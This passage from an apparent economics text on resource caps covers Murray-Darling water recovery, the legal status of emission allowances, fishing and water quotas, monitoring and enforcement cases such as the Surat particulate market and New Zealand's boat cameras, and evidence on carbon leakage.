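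The Authority rejected the findings and said that it had acted lawfully and used the best available science. Government lawyers had advised in 2010 that the Act allowed the Authority to consider economic and social effects. On climate, the Authority said that projections for the Basin varied widely and that it could adjust the limits when it reviewed the Plan. Walker had heard only part of the Authority's side, because the national government went to court to stop its officials from having to testify. Around the same time, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, was much less critical. It reported significant progress in recovering water but warned that the engineering works might not be ready.

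No court has settled the legal dispute. Walker's scientific case looks strong, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if the rivers' needs fell just below a politically sensitive round number. A government may decide to accept some damage to a river to protect farm towns, but if it calls the compromise a sustainable limit, voters can't see what they have given up.

By late 2023 the government had recovered only about 26 of the extra 450 gigalitres. The Restoring Our Rivers Act, passed that year, extended the deadline to the end of 2027, removed the limit on buybacks and dropped the condition that had made the water so hard to recover. By then many entitlements cost several times as much as they had when the first purchases were made, so waiting had been expensive for taxpayers.

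The law requires the Authority to review the Basin Plan in 2026, including its limits and the effects of climate change. In November, the New England Times reported that a major review had identified the reforms the Basin needed and that conservationists thought the rest was up to politicians. The water minister must approve any change to the limits, and either house of parliament can reject it, as the Senate did at first with the 70-gigalitre reduction in the north.

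The government is also reviewing the Water Act. New England Times' *Water watchdog pushes for Basin overhaul* (2026) reports that in September the Basin's water watchdog called the review a chance to fix failures that drought had exposed. In *Water Act review* (2026), written for the campaign group Environmental Justice Australia, Bulling sees some good news for the rivers in the review so far. On 3 December the government released the Productivity Commission's *National Water Reform 2026* (2026), which assesses how far each state has met the goals of a 2004 agreement, including the goal of returning over-allocated rivers to a sustainable level.

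### Cutting everyone's share or buying some back

When the total is too high, an authority can cut every share by the same proportion or buy some shares and retire them. If holders can trade, mostly the same people should end up with the water either way.

Suppose a rice farm and an orchard each use 100 megalitres a year, and the river can spare only 160. The rice farm earns A$100 from each megalitre and the orchard A$400, and a season's water sells for A$200 a megalitre. After a proportional cut, each farm has 80 megalitres, and the orchard buys 20 from the rice farm. With a buyback, the government pays the rice farm for 40 megalitres each year. Either way, the orchard uses 100 megalitres and the rice farm 60.

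| Gain or loss in a year | Proportional cut | Buyback |
|---|---|---|
| Rice farm | A$0 | gains A$4,000 |
| Orchard | loses A$4,000 | A$0 |
| Taxpayers | A$0 | lose A$8,000 |

The choice between proportional cuts and buybacks is mainly about who pays, and the law partly determines what the state owes holders whose rights it cuts. Proportional cuts are quick and cost taxpayers nothing, but every holder has a reason to fight them. Buybacks turn some of those opponents into willing sellers, but the state may also pay for use that would never have happened, as in New Zealand's fisheries. Neither remedy compensates the neighbours. If half the farms on an irrigation channel give up their water, the others have to maintain the whole channel and the town loses customers, whether the water was bought or cut.

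Proportional cuts for mackerel would be simple in principle. To reduce the 2026 catch from the expected 400,000 tonnes to the advised 174,357, every country would have had to limit its catch to about 44% of the expected amount. But nobody has the authority to order this, and no government seems likely to pay another to leave fish in the sea. The only remedy is probably a rule that all the countries sign.

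A rule adopted before anyone knows who will lose from it avoids many of these fights. It works best where one authority controls the whole resource, as Iceland does with cod, and is much harder to introduce once people hold valuable rights to more than the resource can bear. The EU had to withdraw surplus carbon allowances before its cap began to constrain emissions. In the Murray-Darling, it probably made sense to buy back the excess once, but repeating this every time the climate gets drier would be very expensive. Allocations that give the river a fixed share of the available water would spread that loss without another purchase.

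Rules also go out of date. ICES tested a long-term strategy for mackerel in 2020, but later catches and changes to the stock model mean it is no longer cautious enough. In their December 2025 deal, the UK government and the other three asked ICES to test a new one. When the stock is below the trigger, the new strategy would lower the fishing rate in proportion and stop countries from carrying quota over to the next year or borrowing from that year's quota, although the deal itself allowed both for 2026. Above the trigger, it would stop the TAC from falling by more than 20% or rising by more than 25% in a year. Given their record of exceeding the advice, the governments also sensibly asked what would happen if catches ran 10%, 20% or 30% above it every year.

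## What the law says a holder owns

While Australia's national government was buying water rights from willing farmers in the Murray-Darling Basin, New South Wales cut some farmers' groundwater rights there by about two-thirds. The farmers sued for compensation and lost, although lenders had commonly counted these rights when valuing farms as security.

The question of whether a share is property combines three questions: whether the holder can sue a thief or a rival who takes it, whether the state can shrink or cancel it without paying compensation, and whether the holder can sell it or borrow against it. Many legal systems protect holders against thieves and let them sell their shares, but still allow the state to cut those shares without compensation.

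### Stolen allowances

In January 2010 a thief used a fraudulent email to get into the emissions account of Armstrong, a German maker of floor coverings. The thief took 21,000 EU allowances, which ended up with Winnington, an English trading company that sold them on immediately. Nobody knew who the thief was, so the English High Court had to decide in *Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd* (2012) which company should bear the loss.

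An EU allowance is only a numbered entry in an electronic registry. The judge still decided that it was property, using a test from an earlier case about waste licences. According to a summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the test requires that the law exempt the holder from a fine, that the holder be able to transfer the exemption, and that the exemption have value.

The thief held the allowances on trust for Armstrong from the moment of the theft, as the law firm Clifford Chance's *Armstrong v Winnington* (2012) explains. Winnington had to pay because it knew the seller might have no right to the allowances and deliberately avoided finding out, according to LCCSA's *Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd* (2012).

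The ruling left honest buyers less certain of their position. *Intangible Property and Proprietary Restitution in the High Court*, by Chambers and Buckingham, says it raised as many questions as it answered, including how legal title passes. Suppose a stolen allowance goes through five traders. The fifth may have to give it back if title stays with the victim. But if title passes with each registry entry, the victim may be able to recover only from traders who knew or suspected something was wrong.

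This uncertainty had already disrupted the market. In January 2011, after thieves took about 2 million allowances from several national registries, the European Commission suspended transfers. When trading resumed, buyers worried about buying stolen allowances. The EU later changed its registry rules so that a buyer acting in good faith gets good title even if the seller had none.

That rule makes trading safer but leaves victims worse off. The cement maker Holcim lost 1.6 million allowances from its Romanian account in 2010 and got only 600,000 back. The Commission refused Holcim's request for help tracing the rest, and the EU's courts rejected its claim for damages in 2014 and, on appeal, in 2016.

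### When the state cuts a share

The US Congress provided for cuts in advance. The U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units* defines an allowance as a "limited authorization" that "does not constitute a property right", and lets the government end it. Yet the same section lets anyone hold allowances and sell them permanently, and the owner of a plant that shuts down keeps receiving them. Joskow and Schmalensee therefore call them "technically" not property. Companies still argued over who owned them. In 1996 a federal appeals court let Ormet, an aluminium maker, sue a power company in federal court for a share of one plant's allowances.

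Congress used the same wording for allowances to make or import HFCs. Its fisheries law treats a quota as a permit that the government may revoke or limit at any time without compensation. The law also gives the holder no title to a fish before it is caught.

American courts have treated fishing quota as property for some purposes. In 1998 an appeals court agreed that a fisherman named Foss, who had applied too late for Alaskan quota, had a property interest in it. This meant the government owed him a fair procedure, which the court found it had provided. In 2004 another appeals court overturned an award of about $37 million to the owner of a large trawler whose permits Congress had cancelled, holding that the owner had no property right to fish in US waters.

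The Australian groundwater case depended on the meaning of "acquisition" in the constitution, which lets the national parliament make laws for the acquisition of property only on just terms, meaning fair compensation. In 2008 New South Wales replaced the farmers' licences with new ones that cut the water allowed to two of the companies by about 70% and to the third by 66%. The state offered them payments of A$818,730 and A$93,830, which the national government conceded did not amount to just terms, according to the High Court of Australia's *ICM Agriculture Pty Ltd v The Commonwealth* (2009).

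Six of the seven judges ruled against the farmers. Three of the six accepted that the old licences were property and three left that question open, but all six agreed that there had been no acquisition, because an acquisition requires someone to gain. The High Court of Australia's own summary, *ICM Agriculture Pty Ltd v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2009), explains that the state had always had the power to limit pumping, so the cut gave it no more control over the water than before. Other farmers gained at most a chance of larger allocations. The judges considered an earlier case about mining rights different because the national government had gained in that case, since it no longer had to let a company remove minerals from its land.

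The US Constitution uses the word "taken" instead, and the judges noted that destroying a right can count as taking it. This difference may help explain why Congress was careful to say that allowances weren't property.

The Australian reasoning suits a shared resource, because if every limit on pumping counted as an acquisition, the state would have to pay people to stop draining the aquifer. But the reasoning seems to allow a cut of 100% as easily as one of 70%, which is hard on a farmer who borrowed money relying on a licence.

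The Australian High Court has treated several valuable rights as "inherently defeasible", meaning that the possibility of losing them was part of the right from the start. Parliament had created all of those rights, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Commonwealth v Yunupingu* (2024). The national government argued that native title, the land rights of Indigenous Australians under their own laws, was also inherently defeasible. On 12 March 2025 the court unanimously disagreed and held that extinguishing native title could be an acquisition of property, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing no. 131* (2025). A right that is older than the state's scheme may therefore get more protection than a state-created quota or licence. The Māori claim to New Zealand's fisheries was also older than the quotas.

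Governments can compensate holders for some cuts and not others. In their 2004 water agreement, Australian governments divided the risk of later cuts by cause. Holders bear losses from drought and climate change, while governments pay for losses from changes in policy. If better science shows that the river needs more water, holders bear the first 3% of the cut in any ten years and governments pay for the rest. So if new research leads to a 10-megalitre cut in a 100-megalitre entitlement, the holder bears the loss of 3 megalitres and governments pay for the other 7. This seems fair, but it gives holders and governments a reason to argue over whether policy or climate caused a cut.

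New Zealand's quotas are much closer to ordinary property, but holders get no compensation by law when a minister lowers the total allowable catch (TAC). In a 1997 dispute over snapper, the country's Court of Appeal reasoned that quota is valuable property but comes with the possibility of a reduction. The English High Court reached a similar result in 2013. It accepted that units of UK fishing quota were possessions under human rights law, but let the government give smaller boats some of the quota that larger operators had consistently left unused, without compensating those operators.

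Under Iceland's fisheries law, fish stocks belong to the nation, and a quota gives its holder no ownership. Holders can still sue when ministers break the allocation rules. In 2018 Iceland's Supreme Court found the state liable to two fishing companies that had received less mackerel quota than the law entitled them to.

The EU has never settled the legal status of an allowance. Its emissions trading directive defines one as permission to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide in a given period, valid only for the purposes of the directive, and leaves other questions about its status largely to national law. France, for example, treats allowances as movable property. Since 2018 the EU has also classed them as financial instruments, which lets supervisors police insider trading but doesn't settle questions of ownership. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that, for value added tax, allowances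 resemble patents and licences.

The Court of Justice also ruled in 2017 that EU law allowed Luxembourg to take back, without compensation, allowances it had issued for an ArcelorMittal steelworks that had stopped production. The company had not told the authorities beforehand that production was ending, so in the court's view the allowances were never valid. An American power company that closed a plant would have kept its sulfur allowances.

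### Selling and borrowing

New Zealand keeps a public register of quota that works much like a land register. A sale takes effect when the buyer's name goes on the register, and a bank can register a mortgage there, so a later buyer can see the debt. A bank that lends against quota still bears the risk that the total allowable catch will be lowered.

Under Icelandic law, nobody owns fishing quota, and boat owners can't mortgage it on its own. But once a bank has a mortgage on a boat, the owner can't transfer the boat's quota elsewhere without the bank's consent. This gives the bank most of the protection it would get from a mortgage on the quota itself.

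| Share | Legal status | Compensation for a general cut | Use as security for a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sulfur allowance | expressly not property | none | the law anticipates financing deals |
| EU allowance | depends on national law | none when the EU issues fewer | depends on national law |
| New Zealand fishing quota | property on a public register | none | registered mortgage |
| Icelandic fishing quota | no ownership | none | only through a mortgage on the boat |
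| New South Wales groundwater licence before 2008 | property according to some High Court judges, left open by others | none required, some offered | added to the value of the land |

The legal status of permits varies widely, but it has almost no effect on whether the state must compensate holders for a cut that applies to all of them. It matters more in disputes between private parties, especially over what creditors can seize when a company goes bankrupt.

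### New rules for carbon credits

Governments are now trying to settle the same questions for carbon credits, which certify that a project has reduced emissions or removed carbon dioxide from the air. Private organisations issue many of these credits, so often no statute defines the holder's rights. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that works on private law, has drafted principles that countries could adopt. The principles don't cover allowances that governments issue.

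UNIDROIT (2026) argues that credits can be property because people can identify, control and transfer them, and one person's use of a credit prevents another's. Its draft would protect an innocent buyer who gets a credit from its registered holder, provided the registry records the transfer and the buyer meets any conditions in national law. Without such a rule, a buyer would have to worry about every earlier sale. A lender that becomes the registered holder or signs an agreement giving it control would have priority over one that only filed a notice, even if the notice came first.

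Under the draft, a credit can also turn out never to have existed. Suppose a bank lends money against 1,000 credits, and an investigation shows that the project never reduced emissions. Unless someone corrects the problem, the credits are void from the outset and give the bank no security. If the problem is discovered only because of scientific advances, the cancellation takes effect from the day the registry records it, so earlier ownership stands.

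UNIDROIT, which argues that legal uncertainty makes trading more expensive, published a revised draft for consultation in July 2026. Its drafting group was due to consider the responses in October. The draft has to specify which country's property law applies when the project, the registry and the buyer are in different countries. In the *Experts' Group consensus position on the current text* (2025), experts at the Hague Conference (HCCH), which works on conflicts between national laws, wanted governments to consult each other more on that point.

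A UK law passed in December 2025 confirms that something can be property in England even if it is neither a physical object nor a claim against another person. This removes one obstacle to treating allowances and credits as property, because they never fitted those two traditional categories very well.

### Does weak title put off investors?

Supporters of strong property rights predict that people will pay less for a share the state can cancel, and invest less in using it. If buyers require a 5% return, a permanent quota earning €1,000 a year is worth €20,000, but only about €16,500 if there is a 1% chance each year that the state will cancel it without compensation.

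But this calculation depends on how likely the state is to cancel the quota, and the legal label is a poor guide to that. American power companies banked and traded billions of dollars' worth of sulfur allowances, although Congress had refused to call them property. In Alaska, newcomers came to hold more than half of the halibut quota, mostly by buying it, although the government could revoke it without compensating holders. People will evidently put a lot of money into shares without full title, but these markets can't show how much more they would have paid for better protection.

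Secure title against other traders seems to matter more than protection from political decisions. Buyers of EU allowances became nervous in 2011 because they couldn't tell which ones had been stolen. Traders can estimate political risk from public debate, but they have no good way to check whether one allowance among millions has a defect in its ownership history.

Full ownership also wouldn't protect holders from the most expensive kind of loss, a fall in the value of their shares. Ownership protects only the number of shares someone has, and their value depends on how scarce the government keeps them. Court rulings, for example, made sulfur allowances almost worthless without taking any from their holders.

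Weak title probably discourages investment in fishing and farming more than investment in cutting pollution. A fishing boat or an orchard may be nearly useless without the quota or water that goes with it. But a power company that doubts its allowances will last has a good reason to install a scrubber, which will keep cutting emissions whatever happens to the allowances.

The best test would compare similar shares under the same cap, some with a promise of compensation and some without. If sale prices and the interest banks charged on loans against the shares were about the same for both, weak title would do little harm. A large gap in prices would support the property view, particularly if holders with the promise also invested more in boats or irrigation.

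But more investment would not always be a benefit. In 1984 the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed that full compensation can lead landowners to build too much on land that the state may later need. Similarly, farmers who are sure of being paid for any cut to their water share have little reason to avoid planting an orchard over an aquifer that is running dry.

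## Measuring use and enforcing the limit

A registry can show who owns an allowance, but it doesn't measure how much the owner emits. For a cap to work, the authority has to measure how much people use, link that use to the right holder, and punish anyone who uses more than their shares permit.

If both plants in the earlier example report only 80% of their emissions, their reports add up to the cap of 120 tonnes, but they emit 150. The price of an allowance also falls from €60 to about €47, so meeting the cap appears to cost less than it does.

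Fines must be higher when some cheating goes undetected. If an allowance costs €60 and the authority catches one hidden tonne in ten, cheating saves money on average unless the fine is at least €600 a tonne. Better monitoring lets a regulator deter cheating with smaller fines, which it is more likely to impose.

### Monitors in American smokestacks

American power plants have to report their sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide continuously, mostly using instruments in the smokestack, according to EPA's *Part 75 Policy and Technical Resources*. For sulfur dioxide, one instrument measures the concentration in the gas and another measures how fast the gas flows:

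pounds per hour = 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × parts per million × cubic feet per hour

A stack that releases 100 million cubic feet of gas an hour, with sulfur dioxide at 200 parts per million, emits 3,320 pounds of sulfur dioxide an hour, or about 1.7 tons. If a monitor breaks, the plant must estimate the missing data, and the rules require higher estimates as gaps become more common. A plant therefore gains very little by switching off a monitor when emissions are high.

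A power plant that emits more than its allowances cover automatically owes a penalty of about $5,053 per excess ton for 2025 and about $5,200 for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025). Allowances are now almost free, so no sensible company would risk the penalty to avoid buying them.

### Calculated emissions in Europe and China

Most plants in the EU system calculate their carbon dioxide from the fuel they burn:

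emissions = tonnes of fuel × energy per tonne × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

A plant can calculate its carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. If it burns 100,000 tonnes of coal, with 25 gigajoules of energy per tonne and 0.0946 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, it emits 236,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A further factor allows for any carbon that doesn't burn. This method is accurate because almost all the carbon in the fuel becomes carbon dioxide, and the plant has invoices for the fuel. It would work badly for soot, because the amount that filters remove varies from day to day.

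An independent verifier then checks each company's report. The company chooses and pays the verifier, which is a weakness. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The EU still lets companies pay their verifiers, but national accreditation bodies supervise the verifiers.

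China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021, also calculated power plants' emissions from their fuel. A plant that didn't test its coal had to assume 33.56 tonnes of carbon per terajoule of energy, at least a fifth more than most coal contains. The high default was meant to encourage testing, but it also gave plants a reason to use fake tests. In March 2022 the environment ministry accused four consulting and testing firms of offences that included fabricating test reports and coal samples.

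If a plant emits 1 million tonnes but the default would put its emissions at 1.2 million, faking a test to avoid the default saves it 10 million yuan at 50 yuan an allowance. Until May 2024, the maximum fine for a false report was 30,000 yuan. Since then, the fine has been at least 500,000 yuan, and five to ten times the illegal gain in larger cases.

### The Surat trial

The best evidence on whether a market can work where enforcement has been weak comes from Surat, an industrial city of 7 million people in Gujarat. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial that they designed with the state's pollution regulator. The trial tested the world's first market for emissions of particulate matter, the soot and dust from burning coal.

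The regulator ordered 318 large plants, most of them in textiles, to install continuous monitors. A random draw put 162 in the market and left 156 under the old rules, which limited the concentration of dust in the chimney gas and relied on occasional inspections. The market ran for ten periods of four to six weeks between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break for the Covid lockdown.

Each permit covered one kilogram of particulates and expired at the end of the period. The regulator gave plants 80% of the permits free, in proportion to the capacity of their boilers and heaters, and auctioned the rest. It first set the cap at 280 tonnes a month, then lowered it to 170 when the monitors showed that the first cap was too loose.

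Plants paid a deposit, usually 200,000 rupees, and lost 200 rupees for every kilogram they emitted without a permit. Permits sold for only 5 to 16 rupees per kilogram. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456, and it hadn't paid its deposit. The regulator ordered it to close and let it reopen two weeks later, after it paid the deposit and a penalty of 652,000 rupees. The penalty was more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

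Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the trial, only 66% of them had met the old concentration limit, though the two rules limit different things. Among the 292 plants with usable data, those in the market emitted 20–30% less than the others. The exact figure depends on how the researchers filled gaps in the readings, since plants outside the market had less reason to keep their monitors running.

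To estimate costs, Greenstone and colleagues used the plants' 8,433 bids for permits, which show how much each plant would pay to avoid cutting another kilogram of emissions. They calculated that the market lowered the cost of running pollution controls by 11% for the same total emissions.

In an earlier trial in Gujarat, installing the monitors alone had no effect on emissions, because under the old rules only samples that inspectors took in person could justify a penalty. The Surat market combined monitors with automatic fines, a falling cap and trading, so its trial can't show how much each contributed to the fall in emissions. A third group of plants with the same monitors and fines but no trading would have helped isolate the effect of trading. The cost estimate suggests that the cap and fines produced the cuts, while trading mainly made them cheaper.

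Gujarat is setting up a second particulate market in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulfur dioxide, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

### Cameras on New Zealand's fishing boats

Fishing crews can throw fish overboard at sea before anyone on land counts them. For most of the quota system's history, New Zealand relied heavily on what skippers reported. NZ Sport Fishing, a recreational fishers' group, describes leaked government reports of widespread dumping and misreporting, which led to an independent inquiry in 2016. The same year, a study led from the University of Auckland estimated that New Zealand's total catch between 1950 and 2010 was about 2.7 times the reported figure. Officials disputed the estimate.

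In August 2023 the government began a wider rollout of cameras on boats. *Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels* (Bolger, 2024) compares what skippers reported once cameras were on board with earlier reports from the same boats, going back to 2018. RNZ (2024) gives figures from two months later, when a few more boats had cameras.

| Reported by boats with cameras | February 2024 | April 2024 |
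|---|---|---|
| Dolphin captures | 2.5 times as many | 7 times as many |
| Albatross interactions | 3.7 times as many | more than 3 times as many |
| Fish species in the catch | up 25% | up 34% |
| Volume of fish discarded | up 30% | up 46% |

Reports of discarded undersized snapper from trawlers rose almost thirteenfold. Most of the increase probably came from better reporting, since crews are unlikely to have started catching more dolphins or small snapper just as the cameras arrived. In an earlier camera trial, skippers' reports of captured seabirds also doubled, from 0.0044 to 0.0089 per thousand hooks, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries.

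The size of the increases is less certain. Dolphin captures are rare, so a few more reports can greatly change the multiple. Seafood New Zealand complains in *The value add of cameras* that a rise of 950% can mean about one extra fish each time a crew hauls in its gear.

By February 2024 reviewers had watched footage of about 2,100 of almost 6,500 fishing events, such as a single tow of a trawl net, and referred 41 to investigators. This low referral rate reflects how crews behave when they know someone may be watching. If reviewers watch about a third of the footage and notice every illegal discard in it, a fine of a little over three times the gain would make cheating unprofitable.

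### Unmetered and stolen water

In July 2017 the Australian television programme Four Corners alleged that irrigators in the northern Murray-Darling Basin were taking water they had no right to, and that state officials had failed to pursue them. The Basin Authority had spent only A$1.7 million of its A$44.7 million budget on compliance in the previous financial year, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Compliance and the Murray-Darling Basin Authority*. In 2018 the Basin governments signed an agreement to improve metering and enforcement.

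Progress has been uneven. These figures for 2023–24 come from the *Murray-Darling Basin Metering Report Card* (2025), in which the Inspector-General of Water Compliance relies on data from the states without guaranteeing their accuracy.

| State | Water use that is metered | Meters that send readings to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia | 99% | 0% |
| Victoria | 98% | 62% |
| New South Wales | 81% | 29% |
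| Queensland | 68% | 3% |

The largest gap is in floodplain harvesting, in which farms use banks and dams to catch water that spreads across flat land after heavy rain. Queensland farms took an estimated 215 gigalitres this way, and meters recorded only 13% of it. The unmetered water, roughly 187 gigalitres, is more than two and a half times the 70 gigalitres that the Senate and the government disputed in the northern Basin. In New South Wales, 122 meters served 513 licensed floodplain storages, although one meter can cover several.

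New South Wales wanted accurate, tamper-evident meters to cover 95% of water use by 1 December 2026. By March, meters that met the rules covered 37% of licensed entitlements, or 70% counting only the pumps and other works that the state assumed were in use, according to the NSW Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water's *Non-urban metering review implementation quarterly report* (2026).

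Nobody knows how much water people steal, and the thieves usually get away with it, according to The Conversation's *Water theft laws and penalties in the Murray-Darling Basin*. Loch, Pérez-Blanco and colleagues (2020), in *Grand theft water and the calculus of compliance*, warn that theft becomes more likely when regulators set penalties without understanding what water is worth. If a farmer steals 100 megalitres worth A$200 each and has a one in twenty chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed A$400,000 to deter the theft. In a drought the water may be worth several times as much, so a fine that worked in a wet year may be too low.

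Poor measurement also makes enforcement hard to judge. The inspector-general's 2022 review, *Compliance and enforcement across the Murray–Darling Basin* (2023), found more compliance activity since 2018 but could not clearly show how much compliance itself had improved. Prosecutions could fall because farmers are stealing less water or because inspectors are missing more of the theft.

### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

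The Montreal Protocol's limits depend on what governments report about production and trade, and those reports leave out illegal factories. But CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, lasts for decades and has no natural source, so scientists can work out total emissions from its concentration in the air.

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas, and 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, 60,000 tonnes must have been emitted. If it falls by about 30,000 tonnes the next year, emissions have risen to nearly 70,000, even if governments report no increase.

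The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was still falling in the 2010s, but more slowly than expected. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Old fridges and foam were still leaking the gas, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so the rise suggested new production.

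To find the source, researchers combined computer models of the winds with measurements from Gosan in South Korea and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where stations were close enough to detect polluted air from eastern China. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by members of the team, reports that emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase, most of which came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise.

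China then cracked down on illegal production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Global emissions fell rapidly in 2019. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) used the same two stations to show that emissions from the region had fallen too. The timing makes it likely that the crackdown worked.

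Air measurements revealed cheating that official reports had missed, but the first published warning came about five years after the rise began. The samples could identify a region but not a particular factory, so China still needed inspectors on the ground. Part of the global rise was never firmly explained. The method is also much harder to apply to carbon dioxide, because plants and oceans absorb and release far more of it than people emit.

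### What good measurement costs

Emissions are easiest to measure at large chimneys. Monitoring in Surat costs about $5,000 per plant a year, while an average plant outside the market spent about $350,000 a year on electricity. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that extending the market to all 906 of the city's solid-fuel plants would bring health benefits worth at least 25 times the costs, including the monitors.

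Putting a monitor on every car and home boiler would be too expensive, so the EU's planned second market will count fuel at the suppliers, much as the Montreal Protocol counts chemicals at factories and borders. This works for carbon dioxide because the type and amount of fuel determine the emissions, whoever burns it.

Pumped water is also fairly cheap to measure. The Australian government is spending A$22.6 million to connect at least 5,050 meters to regulators' systems, at up to about A$4,500 each. It paid nearly that much for two megalitres of water entitlement in the early buybacks, so cost hardly justifies a farm with hundreds of megalitres not having a meter. Floodplain water is harder to measure because it arrives over a wide area, so farms have to measure the level of their dams instead.

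Fish are the most expensive to monitor properly. Officials can count landings at the dock, but monitoring discards requires an observer or camera at sea. Bolger forecasts that cameras on 255 boats will cost NZ$15.3 million a year to run, or NZ$60,000 a boat, before any savings on human observers. New Zealand limits the expense by leaving out most of its roughly 800 boats. It chose the 255 based on their fishing method and risk to protected species such as dolphins and albatrosses. These boats land about 85% of the inshore fish catch, so this seems a sensible compromise.

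All of these methods measure something that happened. Offset credits also depend on a baseline, which has to be estimated because no instrument can measure what would have happened without the project.

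## Activity that moves outside the cap

A cap limits only the plants, boats or pumps it covers. If the carbon price leads a French cement works to make less and a Turkish one makes more to replace it, France records a cut, but some of the emissions have simply moved. Economists call this leakage, a rise in use outside the cap that the cap itself causes:

leakage rate = rise outside the cap / fall inside it

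If a 10-tonne cut inside the cap causes a 3-tonne rise outside it, the leakage rate is 30% and the net cut is 7 tonnes. If the rate is above 100%, the cap increases total emissions. The rate is negative if emissions outside the cap fall too, for example because a company develops a cleaner process to save allowances and then uses it in its foreign factories. Leakage has to be estimated, like the baseline for an offset credit.

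The rate also depends on how dirty the replacement is. Suppose a coal plant emits 1 tonne for each megawatt-hour of electricity and a gas plant emits 0.4. If a capped coal plant generates 10 megawatt-hours less and a gas plant across the border generates 10 more, all the production has moved but the leakage rate is only 40%. If the capped plant burns gas and the one across the border burns coal, the rate is 250%.

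### How leakage happens

The most familiar kind of movement outside the cap is relocated production. Customers can switch to foreign suppliers within months. Companies can also build their next factory abroad, which takes much longer to show up in the figures and is harder to reverse.

Leakage can also happen through fuel prices. If Europe burns less coal, the world price of coal falls and other countries burn more of it, even if no factory moves.

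The third kind is relabelled trade, often called resource shuffling. California's carbon market counts emissions from imported electricity. Suppose a neighbouring state's coal plant sells 100 megawatt-hours to California, while its hydroelectric dam sells the same amount locally. If they swap customers, California records 100 tonnes less carbon dioxide, but both plants run as before, so the leakage rate is 100%. California bans such swaps, with exceptions, but they are hard to tell from ordinary business. In 2013 Southern California Edison sold its share of two coal units in New Mexico to an Arizona utility, and the units kept running. A separate California law against long-term investment in coal power had also given the company a reason to sell.

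### Evidence from Europe

Economic models usually predict a good deal of leakage. In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies of carbon markets. The predicted rates ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. Studies of actual leakage in Europe have mostly found much less.

In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) calculated how much carbon went into the goods that countries traded and tested whether the EU system had changed those flows. They used four measures of the policy's strictness and found no evidence of leakage with any of them.

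Multinational companies should be the quickest to move production, since they already have factories abroad. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) studied 1,122 of them over the period 2007 to 2014, including 261 with plants in the EU system. Europe's share of total emissions didn't fall faster at those 261 than at the others, as it should have if they were moving emissions out of Europe. The results rule out a leakage rate above 14% within these companies. The companies reported their own emissions, but their European figures closely matched the verified ones. A bigger limitation is that allowances cost only about €10 on average in those years. The method also can't detect a European company losing customers to a foreign rival.

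More recent work has found some leakage. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, studied French manufacturers' imports from outside the EU system. They compared goods whose production the system regulates in Europe, such as steel and cement, with unregulated goods from the same countries. They estimate that the system raised the non-EU share of an average manufacturer's regulated imports from 29.7% to 34% between 2004 and 2019. The effect became statistically significant only in 2013, which may explain why Naegele and Zaklan, whose data ended in 2011, found no leakage. According to Liberty Street Economics' *What Can Undermine a Carbon Tax?* (2026), a summary of the research, the shift grew substantially as carbon prices started to rise.

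This is good evidence that buyers changed suppliers, but the import share doesn't measure how many tonnes of emissions moved. The timing is also a little surprising, because the effect appeared in 2013, when allowances cost about €5. Manufacturers may have expected higher prices later. A glut of cheap Chinese steel in the mid-2010s could also have produced part of the pattern, because it affected regulated goods more than others.

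The evidence on investment is similar. Chen and colleagues pooled 25 estimates from four studies of carbon markets in Europe and China and found that the markets clearly increased investment outside their borders. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, model how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a firm puts productive capacity there. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier version of that work found a small effect overall, concentrated in polluting industries. However, research cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that the German companies that invested more abroad were mostly those with little heavy equipment, which can move more easily than a steelworks can.

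### Electricity in the north-eastern United States

Electricity is easier to send across a state border than steel is to ship across an ocean. Since 2009, a group of north-eastern states has capped carbon dioxide from power plants through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), but plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio can sell electricity into those states without buying allowances.

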